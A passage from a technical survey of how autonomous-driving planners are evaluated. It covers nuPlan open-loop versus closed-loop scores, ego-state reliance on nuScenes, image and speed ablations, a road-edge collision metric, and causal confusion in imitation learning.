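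| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned corrections after 2 s | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Apart from the hybrid, the planners with the best open-loop scores have the worst closed-loop scores. nuPlan's team found a similar reversal on a separate set of scenarios. There, Urban Driver, an imitation network that receives the map, the surrounding traffic and the car's motion history, had an OLS of 90 and closed-loop scores of 67 and 68, while IDM had an OLS of 30 and closed-loop scores of 76 and 73.

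PDM-Closed chooses its paths with almost the same formula later used to grade them, but this advantage explains little of its lead over the imitation planners. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested a textbook planner that samples smooth paths around the route and ranks them by its own cost function. It scored 90.4 in CLS-R and 90.0 in CLS-NR, compared with 92.1 and 92.8 for PDM-Closed, although Look tuned the planner's settings on training scenarios using the official score.

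Open-loop and closed-loop scores sometimes agree. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained Urban Driver only on Las Vegas and tested it in all four cities. They call the link between its open-loop and closed-loop results weak, because OLS fell further than CLS outside Las Vegas. But all three scores put the cities in the same order: Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore. OLS indicated where this one network would do badly, even though it ranks different kinds of planner in the wrong order.

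The size of the gap also depends on the manoeuvre. In the same team's breakdown, Urban Driver scored 95 open-loop and 98 to 99 closed-loop when following a long vehicle, but 87 open-loop and only 12 to 14 closed-loop when starting a right turn. IDM also scored low on right turns, at 33 and 40, so they are hard for more than imitation-based planners. Still, a small steering error matters much more in a turn, where it can take the car off the road and reduce the scenario's score to zero.

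### Why a planner that drives well can have a low open-loop score

PDM-Closed's OLS of 42 is compatible with good planning. The score is low partly because none of the planner's proposals exceeds the speed limit, whereas Dauner and colleagues note that the human drivers in nuPlan often did. If the human drives at 12 m/s and the planner holds 10 m/s, the plan is 10 m behind after five seconds and counts as a miss. A steady difference of just over 1.6 m/s, about 6 km/h, produces a miss every time and a score of zero for the scenario. OLS also penalises the planner for choosing a different lane from the human's, even when both lead to the destination.

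A larger reason is the length of the plan. OLS judges all eight seconds, but the controller uses only the first two, and a new plan replaces the old one after a tenth of a second. The car never carries out the later waypoints. Dauner and colleagues measured how much they matter by changing where PDM-Hybrid applies its learned corrections:

| Learned corrections | CLS-R | OLS |
|---|---|---|
| None (PDM-Closed) | 92 | 42 |
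| Only beyond 2 seconds | 92 | 84 |
| Every waypoint | 58 | 87 |

Correcting the later waypoints doubles the open-loop score and leaves the closed-loop score (CLS-R) at 92. Correcting the first two seconds as well adds only three points to the open-loop score but lowers CLS-R by 34.

The doubling reflects a flaw in OLS as a measure of driving rather than a mistake by any planner, since most of the gap between PDM-Closed and the imitators comes from a part of the plan that has no effect on the car. The 34-point loss comes from waypoints that the car does follow, where moving the plan closer to what a human did next made the driving much worse.

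### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

Motional, the self-driving company that produced nuPlan, ran the competition from January to May 2023. It ranked teams by the mean of their three scores on hidden test scenarios. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won, under the team name CS Tu. The official results for the top four, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Team | OLS | CLS-NR | CLS-R | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
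| CS Tu | 82.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 89.5 |
| AutoHorizon | 85.2 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Pegasus | 87.6 | 81.7 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| AID | 84.0 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 82.9 |

The winner had the lowest open-loop score of the four. The other three teams started from a learned path and refined it with an optimiser, collision checks or game theory. Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded that learned planners needed such additional processing to drive, and that combinations of learned and hand-written parts worked best. Across all submissions, the most common scores were 80 to 85 in open-loop evaluation and 65 to 70 in closed-loop.

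The winning version used a modified GC-PGP for its long-range corrections. Dauner and colleagues later replaced GC-PGP with the small network described above. The Val14 scores stayed at 92, 93 and 84, and the time per plan fell from 172 to 96 milliseconds. Predicting the later part of a human's path apparently requires little more than the route and the car's recent motion.

### Limits of the simulated traffic

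Dauner and colleagues warn that neither kind of nuPlan traffic is realistic. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human did, a replayed car behind may drive into it. nuPlan's scoring ignores most of these collisions because it counts only those the ego vehicle could be responsible for. Vehicles can also appear suddenly in front of an ego vehicle that has moved ahead of its recorded position, because the simulation contains only objects that the recording car detected.

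The reactive vehicles avoid some of these problems but are too passive. Each follows the centre line of its lane and adjusts only its speed, so it cannot swerve or move over to let another vehicle in. Karnchanachari and colleagues also caution that these vehicles may unfairly favour planners based on IDM, because the traffic then matches the planner's assumptions. PDM-Closed uses IDM for all 15 of its proposals.

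Imitation planners may be at a disadvantage for the opposite reason, because they learned from human traffic. In *CaRL* (2025), an imitation planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 90 with replayed traffic but 83 with IDM traffic. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, scored 91.3 and 90.6 respectively. So learned planners can drive almost as well as PDM-Closed by nuPlan's measure, at least when trained in closed loop.

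Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM vehicles near the ego vehicle with learned ones that can yield, change lanes and steer around obstacles. They tested planners on a random set of scenarios and on a harder one:

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's recorded path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
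| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Raster model (same type as PlanCNN) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Urban Driver | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |

Replaying the human's recorded drive scores only 76 in IDM traffic, because the surrounding vehicles no longer behave as they did for that driver. PDM-Closed's 16-point lead over the recording is therefore largely an artefact of this mismatch. Its lead over the best imitation planner disappears on hard scenarios once the traffic can interact.

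PDM-Closed's lead over the older imitation planners is more robust. With learned traffic, it is still 31 points ahead of GC-PGP on random scenarios and 21 points ahead on hard ones, so unrealistic traffic does not explain the main result of 2023. Peng and colleagues consider their version fairer, but learned traffic may have its own bias because it imitates recorded drivers, as do the planners whose scores it raises. Papers such as *Driving is a Game* (2025) now use a different learned traffic model as a third setting alongside replay and IDM.

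### The effect of ego history

To find out which inputs PDM-Open depends on, Dauner and colleagues trained it on four combinations:

| Inputs | CLS-R | CLS-NR | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ego state | 51 | 50 | 69 |
| Current ego state and history | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| Current ego state and centre line | 54 | 53 | 85 |
| All three | 54 | 50 | 86 |

Ego state alone matched the best planners on nuScenes, but on nuPlan it reaches an OLS of only 69, well below GC-PGP's 83. Adding the centre line raises the score by 16 points. Over eight seconds, a car may go around a bend that cannot be predicted from its current motion, so the planner needs to know where the road goes. It can still score well without information about other road users. The shortcut in nuPlan's open-loop test is therefore ego state combined with the route.

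Without a centre line, adding history raises the OLS by 3 points and lowers the two closed-loop scores by 13 and 16 points. This is the pattern that de Haan and colleagues described as causal confusion, in which predictions improve but driving gets worse.

With the centre line included, however, history does not lower CLS-R and lowers CLS-NR by only 3 points. A network that is given the path of the road seems much less likely to extrapolate from its past motion. Even without history, PDM-Open scores 53 to 54, still more than 20 points behind IDM. A simpler explanation for much of that gap is that PDM-Open, unlike IDM, has no information about the vehicles it might hit.

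GC-PGP does receive data about other vehicles, and its closed-loop scores are barely better than PDM-Open's, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation either. A change that Dauner and colleagues made to GC-PGP for the competition suggests another cause. The original network generates many possible paths, groups them and returns the most probable group's path. The modified version returns the average of all the paths. With the same ego-state input, its OLS rose from 83 to 84, while its CLS-R fell from 55 to 49 and its CLS-NR from 59 to 50. Averaging tends to reduce the expected distance from the human's path, but the average of a path that passes a parked car and one that waits behind it may hit the car.

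PlanCNN's results also support the idea that ego state is harmful. The planner receives an image of the map and surrounding traffic but no ego state. Among the imitation planners in the 2023 comparison, it had the lowest OLS, at 64, and the highest closed-loop scores, at 72 and 73. Causal confusion would predict this result, since a network cannot copy its own past motion without receiving it as input.

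But PlanCNN also differs from the other planners in architecture and scene representation, and its advantage does not hold in every test. In tests by nuPlan's own team, a raster planner of the same type scored 47 and 46 in closed-loop evaluation, about 20 points below Urban Driver, which does receive the car's motion history. Peng and colleagues found the raster model 8 points ahead of Urban Driver in IDM traffic, level with it in learned traffic, and 5 points behind on hard scenarios with learned traffic. Later experiments isolate the effect of ego state more cleanly by removing or masking it within a single planner.

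## December 2023: what camera-based planners do when their images are blanked

AD-MLP's score showed that a planner can do well on nuScenes without cameras, but not whether planners with cameras use them. In December 2023, Li and colleagues at Nanjing University and NVIDIA tested this by altering the inputs of a trained VAD. Replacing all its camera images with blank ones raised its average L2 error from 0.37 to 0.46 m, while keeping the images and halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 m. The blank images had a larger effect on other measures, increasing the collision rate by almost two thirds and the share of plans that hit the edge of the road by half.

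### An ego-only planner with fewer inputs

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, had given AD-MLP the car's recent path as well as its current motion. Li and colleagues thought this gave AD-MLP an unfair advantage, because UniAD and VAD receive no past positions, and the recorded positions come from a human driver rather than the planner. The recorded positions could also reveal part of the answer. Li and colleagues therefore built Ego-MLP, a similar network that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading angle and driving command.

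Their objection also partly applies to the remaining inputs. Recorded speed and acceleration result from what the human driver has just done, so Ego-MLP can still detect that the driver has begun to brake. But UniAD and VAD can use the same values, so comparing them with Ego-MLP is fair.

Its average L2 error was 0.35 m. The versions of VAD and UniAD that feed ego state directly into the planner scored 0.37 m and 0.46 m. Li and colleagues also tested an untrained rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed, and its error was 0.83 m.

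They scored all the planners with one program and changed how it counts collisions. Under the earlier rule, the collision rate of a plan up to time t was

CR(t) = (number of colliding waypoints) / N, with N = t / 0.5

so a plan that hit a van at the last of its six waypoints counted as one sixth of a collision. Li and colleagues count the whole plan as a collision if any waypoint collides. They argue that the old formula treats each waypoint as an independent event, although a car that has crashed after two seconds will not carry on unharmed to the third. Their program also turns the car's rectangle along the planned path and uses squares of 0.1 m instead of 0.5 m. For the VAD version without direct ego state in its planner, the average collision rate is 0.54% under these rules, compared with a published 0.22%.

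### Two routes for ego state

Ego state can enter UniAD and VAD at two points. The more obvious one is the planner, where the car's speed and other values can be attached to the query it turns into a path. VAD's developers released versions with and without this input. UniAD's official version lacks it, so Li and colleagues added it the same way VAD does.

The second route, which is easier to overlook, is through BEVFormer, the encoder both systems use to build their bird's-eye view. BEVFormer starts from a grid of learned vectors, one for each patch of ground, and fills them with image features. It also passes the ego state through a small network and adds the result to the grid. Any later stage that reads the grid therefore has access to the car's speed, even if the planner has no speed input of its own.

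This addition barely matters for detecting objects. Without it, BEVFormer's mean average precision falls from 41.6 to 41.3, according to Li and colleagues. Planning scores change far more:

| Planner and measure | No ego state | In the bird's-eye view only | In the bird's-eye view and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, average L2 error (m) | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| VAD-Base, average L2 error (m) | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
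| UniAD, average collision rate (%) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| VAD-Base, average collision rate (%) | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Without ego state in either the bird's-eye view or the planner, UniAD and VAD have larger L2 errors than the rule that drives straight at constant speed. VAD's collision rate is also about the same as that rule's 1.08%. The middle column shows the versions that researchers had usually assumed were free of ego state, at least in planning. Using ego state in the bird's-eye view alone provides about 65% of the total reduction in L2 error from ego state in UniAD, and about 60% in VAD.

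A planner without a speed reading should do worse, because the same view of the road requires a different path at 20 km/h than at 50 km/h. Li and colleagues argue that ego state affects nuScenes scores so strongly that comparisons are meaningless unless every planner receives it in the same way. They say they do not oppose using it.

### Blank and damaged images

For the image tests, Li and colleagues used the official VAD-Base with ego state at both points. They did not retrain it. They either blanked the images from every camera or added simulated weather and glare, then scored the plans along with VAD's detection of objects and its map of the road:

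| Images | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Road-edge collisions (%) | Detection score | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.63 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 | 29.4 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 | 13.0 |
| Blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The L2 error hardly depends on how much VAD can detect. Glare leaves most of its detection intact and adds 7 cm to the error, while blank images eliminate detection and add 9 cm. Much of the increase may therefore come from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the loss of information about the road.

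Li and colleagues write that VAD's planning capabilities "remain largely unaffected" by blank images. This is fair for L2 error, which changes by 9 cm, a small amount compared with the effect of a false speed, but it poorly describes the 64% rise in the collision rate and the 50% rise in road-edge collisions. At three seconds, where the differences are largest, the rates correspond to about 62 colliding plans out of 5,119, up from 34, and about 395 plans that hit the edge of the road, up from 260.

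The change in collisions is less certain than the road-edge result because the numbers are small. All four kinds of weather and glare slightly lowered VAD's collision rate, which is unlikely to mean that they made its driving safer. Samples are also half a second apart, so one badly handled parked car can produce several colliding plans in a row. The road-edge result involves many more plans, and the rate rises under every kind of damage.

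Later papers state the finding more strongly. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking which objects influence a planner, says that removing perception leaves the reported values "almost unchanged". *BEVCast* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a camera-based planner, says that a planner with direct access to ego state stops using the images on nuScenes. The L2 column supports both statements, but the road-edge column does not.

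With its images blanked, VAD has the same information as Ego-MLP, which never had images, but it does worse on L2 error (0.46 against 0.35 m), collisions (0.54% against 0.37%) and road-edge collisions (3.71% against 2.93%). VAD must therefore have learned to rely on its images to some extent. Comparing Ego-MLP with an intact VAD gives a better idea of what the cameras contribute. They do not reduce L2 error, but they reduce collisions by a few hundredths of a percentage point and road-edge collisions by about 16%.

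VAD depends far more on its cameras when it receives no ego state. In that version, blanking the images raises the L2 error from 1.25 to 4.33 m and the collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. The network has learned to estimate the car's speed and path from the images. A version that receives the speed directly during training gains much less from learning to do this.

Li and colleagues blanked the images only for VAD. UniAD may use its cameras more than VAD does, even with ego state in its planner. Its road-edge collision rate is 1.59%, just over half of Ego-MLP's. A rate that low would be hard to achieve from speed and a turn command alone.

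### A false speed reading

For the speed tests, Li and colleagues used the same VAD model and left the images unchanged. They multiplied the speed input by 0, 0.5 or 1.5, or set it to 100 m/s. Tang, Feng and colleagues repeated the tests on their own implementation of VAD in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025). They identify the bird's-eye view as the path by which ego state reaches the planner in that implementation. They also tested VAD on two newer benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores short plans from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, while in Bench2Drive the planner drives in the CARLA simulator.

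| Speed input | L2 error, Li and colleagues (m) | L2 error, Tang and colleagues (m) | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.37 | 0.61 | 81.2 | 44.4 |
| Zero | 6.16 | 5.54 | 51.5 | 14.6 |
| Half | 3.19 | 3.05 | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| One and a half times | 3.20 | 3.22 | 67.9 | 22.8 |
| 100 m/s | 208 | 14.93 | 22.1 | 6.1 |

The length of VAD's plan is almost proportional to the speed input. When the input is zero, VAD plans almost no movement, so the error is roughly the distance the human driver covered. In Li and colleagues' results, this error averages 8.48 m over the waypoints up to three seconds, which corresponds to a steady speed of about 17 km/h, close to the average in the nuScenes logs. When the input is half the true speed, VAD plans to go about half as far, and the error is about half as large.

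The two implementations respond similarly to moderate changes in the speed input, so supplying speed through the bird's-eye view is enough to make the plan follow it. They differ at 100 m/s, far above any speed in the data. VAD's error grows to 208 m when the planner receives the speed directly, but to only 15 m in Tang and colleagues' version.

Li and colleagues see a serious safety risk in this sensitivity. But the speed test gives the planner false information, rather than removing information as the image test does. A careful human driver would also plan a shorter path if told that the car was moving at half its actual speed, since a car cannot double its speed in an instant. A designer should instead worry that the images, which contain evidence of the true speed over successive frames, do so little to correct the false reading.

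Replacing a planner's images with those of another scene is a closer counterpart to giving it a false speed than blanking them is. Wang and colleagues did this to BEVCast, and its error at three seconds rose by 1.79 m. Citing Li and colleagues' results, they had deliberately kept ego state out of the module that produces the path, although BEVCast still adds it to the bird's-eye view. Their test shows that images can matter a good deal in a planner of this kind, but not how much VAD would change under the same treatment.

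The results on the newer benchmarks suggest that a large L2 error is less worrying when the speed input is too low than when it is too high. Halving the speed input multiplied the L2 error in Tang and colleagues' tests by five but lowered VAD's score by only 2.7 points on NAVSIM and 3.1 on Bench2Drive. Increasing the input by half produced nearly the same L2 error but roughly halved the Bench2Drive score. L2 error penalizes plans that are too short and too long about equally, but driving too slowly usually does less harm than driving too fast. The Bench2Drive comparison starts from a low level, however, because this VAD completed only 17% of its routes successfully even with the correct speed.

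### Measuring whether a plan stays on the road

L2 error and collision rate do not specifically penalise a plan for leaving the road. Li and colleagues introduced the Curb Collision Rate (CCR) to measure how often plans do so, and the road-edge figures above come from it. A program draws the road boundaries from the nuScenes map onto a grid of 0.1 m squares and checks whether the car's planned position overlaps them, just as it checks for collisions with other road users.

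The new measure separates planners that the older ones had placed close together. In the table, UniAD and VAD have ego state at both points:

| Planner | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Average CCR (%) | CCR at 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 | 3.24 |
| VAD-Base | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 5.06 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 | 6.60 |
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 | 15.7 |

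Ego-MLP has the lowest L2 error in this group but runs into the road edge more often than UniAD or VAD. At three seconds it does so in about twice as many plans as UniAD. The rule that always goes straight does much worse still, as it should on a sensible test, because it cannot follow a bend. Li and colleagues conclude that rankings by L2 error and collision rate alone are biased.

CCR is also flawed, because the nuScenes map marks some boundaries that a car can drive over, and the human drivers sometimes crossed them. Wang and colleagues use a related measure for BEVCast that excludes moments when the recorded car was off the road. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* also adopted a road-boundary measure from Li and colleagues' work.

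A more basic problem with CCR is that a stationary car will rarely hit a kerb. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, its average CCR fell to 1.23%, lower than that of any planner in the table. The resulting plans were almost stationary and useless. Their L2 error was 6.16 m, and by three seconds 16% of them overlapped another road user, presumably because the replayed traffic drove through the place where the car had stopped. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the metric.

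The same fault hides the effect of blank images on the version of VAD without ego state. Its average CCR is 3.82% with images and 3.81% without them. Li and colleagues explain that when VAD has only a driving command, it plans cautiously and goes straight. This lowers its CCR on samples with the straight command from 3.05% to 1.69%. On turns, where it can't find the road without images, the rate rises from 9.13% to 17.6%. The table in their supplement swaps the labels for straight driving and turning. The figures here use the corrected labels, which are the only ones that agree with their text and the overall averages.

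CCR also exposed a side effect of UniAD's final optimisation step, which steers the plan away from other road users but has no information about the road's edge. Li and colleagues scored the official UniAD with and without it:

| UniAD | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | CCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the final step | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| With the final step | 0.77 | 0.51 | 7.83 |

The optimisation step prevents about one collision in six but makes road-edge collisions more than four times as common. In one example from Li and colleagues, UniAD moves away from possible danger in the oncoming lane and drives into the road boundary on the other side. The original UniAD results had shown the drop in collisions and a slightly higher L2 error, but not the increase in road-edge collisions, which the benchmark did not measure. Li and colleagues switched the step off for their other comparisons.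 They note that an optimiser that took account of everything relevant would come to resemble a traditional hand-written planner.

They also tried a measure that compares the positions successive plans propose for the same moment. Large differences indicate that the planner keeps revising its plan. They found that this measure provided no more information than L2 error and did not pursue it.

### BEV-Planner

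Li and colleagues also needed a simple camera-based planner in which they could control every use of ego state. ST-P3, the usual baseline, was unsuitable because its code filled in missing future positions with positions from other scenes, in both training and testing. Even with corrected code, the comparison would have been unfair, because ST-P3 requires earlier images and makes no plan for the first few samples of a scene, so its score covers a different set of samples.

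Their own planner, BEV-Planner, has no modules for detecting road users, drawing a map or predicting motion. It turns the camera images into a bird's-eye view, joins this to the views from the four previous time steps, and lets a single learned query gather information from the result. A small network then converts the query into waypoints:

path = MLP( attention( Q, B ) )

where Q is the query and B the combined bird's-eye view. The recorded path is its only training target, so it needs no labeled boxes or maps. Most systems shift their past views to match the car's present position, which requires knowledge of the car's motion. BEV-Planner leaves them unshifted to keep that information out.

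Without ego state, BEV-Planner has an average L2 error of 0.55 m, about half UniAD's and less than half VAD's under the same restriction. This weakens one possible reading of the earlier ablations, that a planner cannot score well on nuScenes with cameras alone. UniAD and VAD may have done badly without ego state partly because their designers developed them with it.

Adding ego state to BEV-Planner's bird's-eye view lowers the error to 0.46 m, and also adding ego state to the planner lowers the error to 0.35 m. The gap between the best and worst of the three camera-based planners shrinks from 0.70 m with no ego state to 0.11 m with ego state at both points. Li and colleagues conclude that nuScenes results for planners with ego state reveal little about the rest of their design.

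With full ego state, BEV-Planner also scores close to Ego-MLP. The two have the same L2 error, and BEV-Planner has a collision rate of 0.34% against 0.37% and a slightly worse CCR of 3.16% against 2.93%. It converged much faster in training than the version without ego state. Li and colleagues plotted the strength of its bird's-eye features and found the strongest around and often behind the car, while those of the version without ego state were concentrated on the road ahead. They infer that the network with ego state had learned almost nothing useful from the images. The plots cover only a few scenes, but the scores are consistent with this inference.

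The four past views have surprisingly little effect on BEV-Planner's error, which is 0.55 m with them and 0.57 m when the planner uses images from a single moment. They do lower the collision rate, from 0.73% to 0.59%. The single-moment version has an average error of 0.27 m over the first second. If a wrong speed were the only source of this error, the network would be misjudging the car's speed by about 0.36 m/s on average, or 1.3 km/h. It is unclear how it estimates speed so well without comparing images over time. The surroundings offer some clues, such as a queue at a junction or an empty main road, but these do not seem precise enough.

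BEV-Planner has since become a standard entry in nuScenes results tables, where the change in collision rule causes confusion. Wang and colleagues list its collision rate as 0.59% and VAD-Base's as 0.22%. They note under the table that the underlying methods differ, but a reader who compares the two numbers will conclude that VAD is almost three times as safe. Under Li and colleagues' single rule, VAD-Base's rate is 0.54%.

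### The map experiment

BEV-Planner's weakness is its CCR of 4.26%, which is worse than Ego-MLP's. The planner had never learned to identify the edges of the road, so Li and colleagues added a mapping module based on UniAD's design and trained the two together. CCR fell to 2.60%, as they had expected, but L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%.

They then separated the samples by driving command:

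| Planner | L2 error, straight (m) | L2 error, turns (m) | Collision rate, straight (%) | Collision rate, turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEV-Planner | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| BEV-Planner with map module | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The paper gives 0.48 m for the first entry, but its figures for one, two and three seconds average 0.51 m. On turns, the map module cuts the collision rate by about two thirds but slightly raises the L2 error. On straight samples, it roughly doubles both the collision rate and the L2 error. Only 13% of the evaluated samples have a turn command, so the drop of 1.47 percentage points on turns lowers the overall collision rate by just 0.19 points, less than half the increase from the straight samples.

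Li and colleagues suggest that lane information is of little use on a straight road and may even interfere with planning. That explains why the map module might not help there, but not why it would double the error. The error has already doubled at one second, from 0.27 to 0.54 m, and on a straight road an error that early comes mainly from misjudging the car's speed. It seems more likely that learning to draw a map competed with learning to estimate speed from the images. If so, the experiment shows a drawback of training one network for two tasks, which a planner given the car's speed directly might avoid.

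The improvement on turns also needs some caution, because the version with the map module began training from weights that had already learned to recognise maps, while the plain BEV-Planner in the table did not. When Li and colleagues tested those weights without a map module, the overall collision rate fell from 0.59% to 0.42%. The weights therefore cannot explain the worse results on straight samples, but they may account for part of the gain on turns. How much is unknown, because the breakdown by command does not include a version with these weights and no map module.

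### How much of nuScenes is straight driving

Li and colleagues attribute much of the influence of ego state to the simplicity of nuScenes. From recorded paths, they classify 73.9% of the nuScenes data as straight driving, and they report that 87% of the evaluation samples carry the command to go straight. That command depends only on sideways movement, so it also covers gentle bends, the slow beginnings of turns and stationary cars.

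The straight command can cover several driving states. In Wang and colleagues' more detailed breakdown of 4,969 validation samples, the car is stationary in 15%, pulling away or stopping in 6%, turning in 12%, and driving straight in 68%.

Even so, continuing the car's present motion is often not enough. Wang and colleagues extrapolated each sample from its current speed, acceleration and turning rate, and in 1,859 cases, or 37%, the result was more than 2 m from the recorded position after three seconds. Fewer than 600 samples involve a turn, so many of these cases must carry the straight command. They include moments when a driver brakes for something or pulls away, where a planner that uses its cameras could do better.

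## What the nuScenes results showed about causal confusion

In the final version of their paper, published in 2024, Li and colleagues suspected that the best nuScenes scores came from over-reliance on ego state. Some later papers call this reliance causal confusion. Tang and colleagues, for example, trace the inertia of end-to-end planners to ego state and present their own design as a solution to causal confusion. That conclusion combines three claims, which need different evidence:

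| Claim | Main evidence from nuScenes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A planner can pass the benchmark without perception | AD-MLP and Ego-MLP score about as well as UniAD and VAD | How UniAD and VAD reach their scores |
| VAD's plans depend mainly on ego state | A false speed changes them far more than blank images do | Whether this is a mistake, and whether other planners do the same |
| This dependence is causal confusion | No direct evidence | Whether VAD drives badly because of it |

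The success of an ego-only planner shows that a planner can score well on this test without using the road scene. If a car is travelling at a steady 8 m/s on a straight road, AD-MLP plans to be 24 m ahead after three seconds. A planner that tracks the vehicle in front and measures the gap may also plan 24 m. It would then get the same score, so we couldn't tell from the scores which planner had used the road scene. Zhai and colleagues drew conclusions only about the metrics, and they expected planners with perception to produce much safer paths than AD-MLP.

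Researchers have to change a planner's inputs to learn which ones it uses. Li and colleagues did this with VAD by blanking its images and giving it false speeds. Their results support the claim that VAD depends on ego state, although the evidence is clearer for L2 error than for collisions with the road edge.

De Haan and colleagues' definition of causal confusion also requires the imitator to fail because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. Open-loop evaluation on nuScenes can't show such a failure because the planner never controls the car. It is debatable whether relying on ego state is a mistake.

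### The case for relying on speed

Where a car will be in one second depends mostly on its present speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². One second later it will be between 6 and 11.5 m ahead, whatever the driver sees. A planner that did not account for speed would often propose positions the car could not reach.

On a straight road, the distance covered after time t is

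x(t) = v₀·t + ∫₀ᵗ (t − u)·a(u) du

where v₀ is the present speed and a(u) is the acceleration at each later moment u. The term v₀·t is physics, and the driver's decisions enter only through the integral. The v₀·t term alone would explain why halving VAD's speed input roughly halved its plans. Speed therefore differs from the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, which has no effect on where the car goes.

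Speed is also one of the true causes of a driver's actions. A driver at 10 m/s has to brake for a red light 17 m away, while a driver at 3 m/s can wait. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, gave their camera-based network the car's speed for a similar reason. They argue that without it, the network cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. A method that looks for the true causes of the expert's actions should therefore keep speed as an input.

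This argument is strongest for the first second of a plan. Within three seconds, the car in the example could stop after about 6 m or travel more than 43 m, so its position by then depends mainly on what the driver decides to do.

### What the recorded ego state gives away

The recorded ego state also reflects some of the driver's decisions. When a driver brakes for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration soon change. A planner that receives these values can predict the rest of the stop without detecting the light.

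*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same structure in the brake-light example, where the hazard that makes the expert brake is a hidden common cause of the braking and the lit indicator. A negative acceleration reading is related to the expert's braking in the same way. But when the planner drives, the reading reflects only the planner's own past actions. If the planner has not responded to the red light, its acceleration contains no sign of one.

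Causal confusion can add little to a planner's open-loop error, as an invented dataset illustrates. The car in this dataset travels at 10 m/s and brakes for red lights at a steady 3 m/s². Samples are half a second apart, and 2% of them fall when braking begins, so the car stops once every 25 seconds. An ego-only planner has learned to continue the car's current acceleration until the car stops.

When braking begins, the planner still receives a speed of 10 m/s and an acceleration of zero, so it plans to be 30 m ahead after three seconds. The driver covers 16.5 m, so the error is 13.5 m. Averaged over the dataset, such errors add only 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.27 m to the three-second error. Half a second later, the acceleration reading is −3 m/s², and the planner correctly predicts the rest of the stop at all six remaining samples before the car comes to rest.

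Plans made up to 2.5 seconds before the braking also cover part of the stop, and missing it in those samples too raises the total error to 0.68 m. But the scores of VAD and AD-MLP use an average that gives more weight to early waypoints. With that average, the total is only 0.12 m, including 0.06 m from the samples at the start of braking.

For comparison, blank images raised VAD's error by 0.09 m. A planner's error could therefore rise by about that much if it lost all warning of red lights. This doesn't mean that VAD lost it, since many less serious changes would raise the average error by the same amount.

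In closed loop, the ego-only planner fails like the crude planner at the pedestrian crossing, because its acceleration reading stays at zero. The car crosses the stop line at 10 m/s, about 1.7 seconds after a human would have begun to brake, and may hit crossing traffic.

The same kind of reliance can keep a car from moving. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on expert driving in the CARLA simulator and found what they call the inertia problem. A car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped at the next recorded moment, so the networks learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. When the networks drove, they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. This is better evidence of causal confusion than any nuScenes result, because the failure occurred during driving. It also shows that the speed input, which these researchers considered necessary, can do harm.

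Ego state is therefore both a legitimate input and a source of leaked information. In the braking example, the planner needs the car's speed to work out what motion is physically possible, but the acceleration also shows how the driver has already reacted. Li and colleagues falsified only the speed. A more direct test for causal confusion would keep the true speed and images but falsify the acceleration, for example by giving VAD a reading of zero as it approaches a red light and checking whether it plans to stop.

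### Is it a causal error?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues object to the term "causal confusion". De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that produces a misleading correlation. Spencer and colleagues reply that the experiments recorded these variables, so nothing was hidden. Ordinary imitation would learn the correct rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network that can represent the expert's behaviour.

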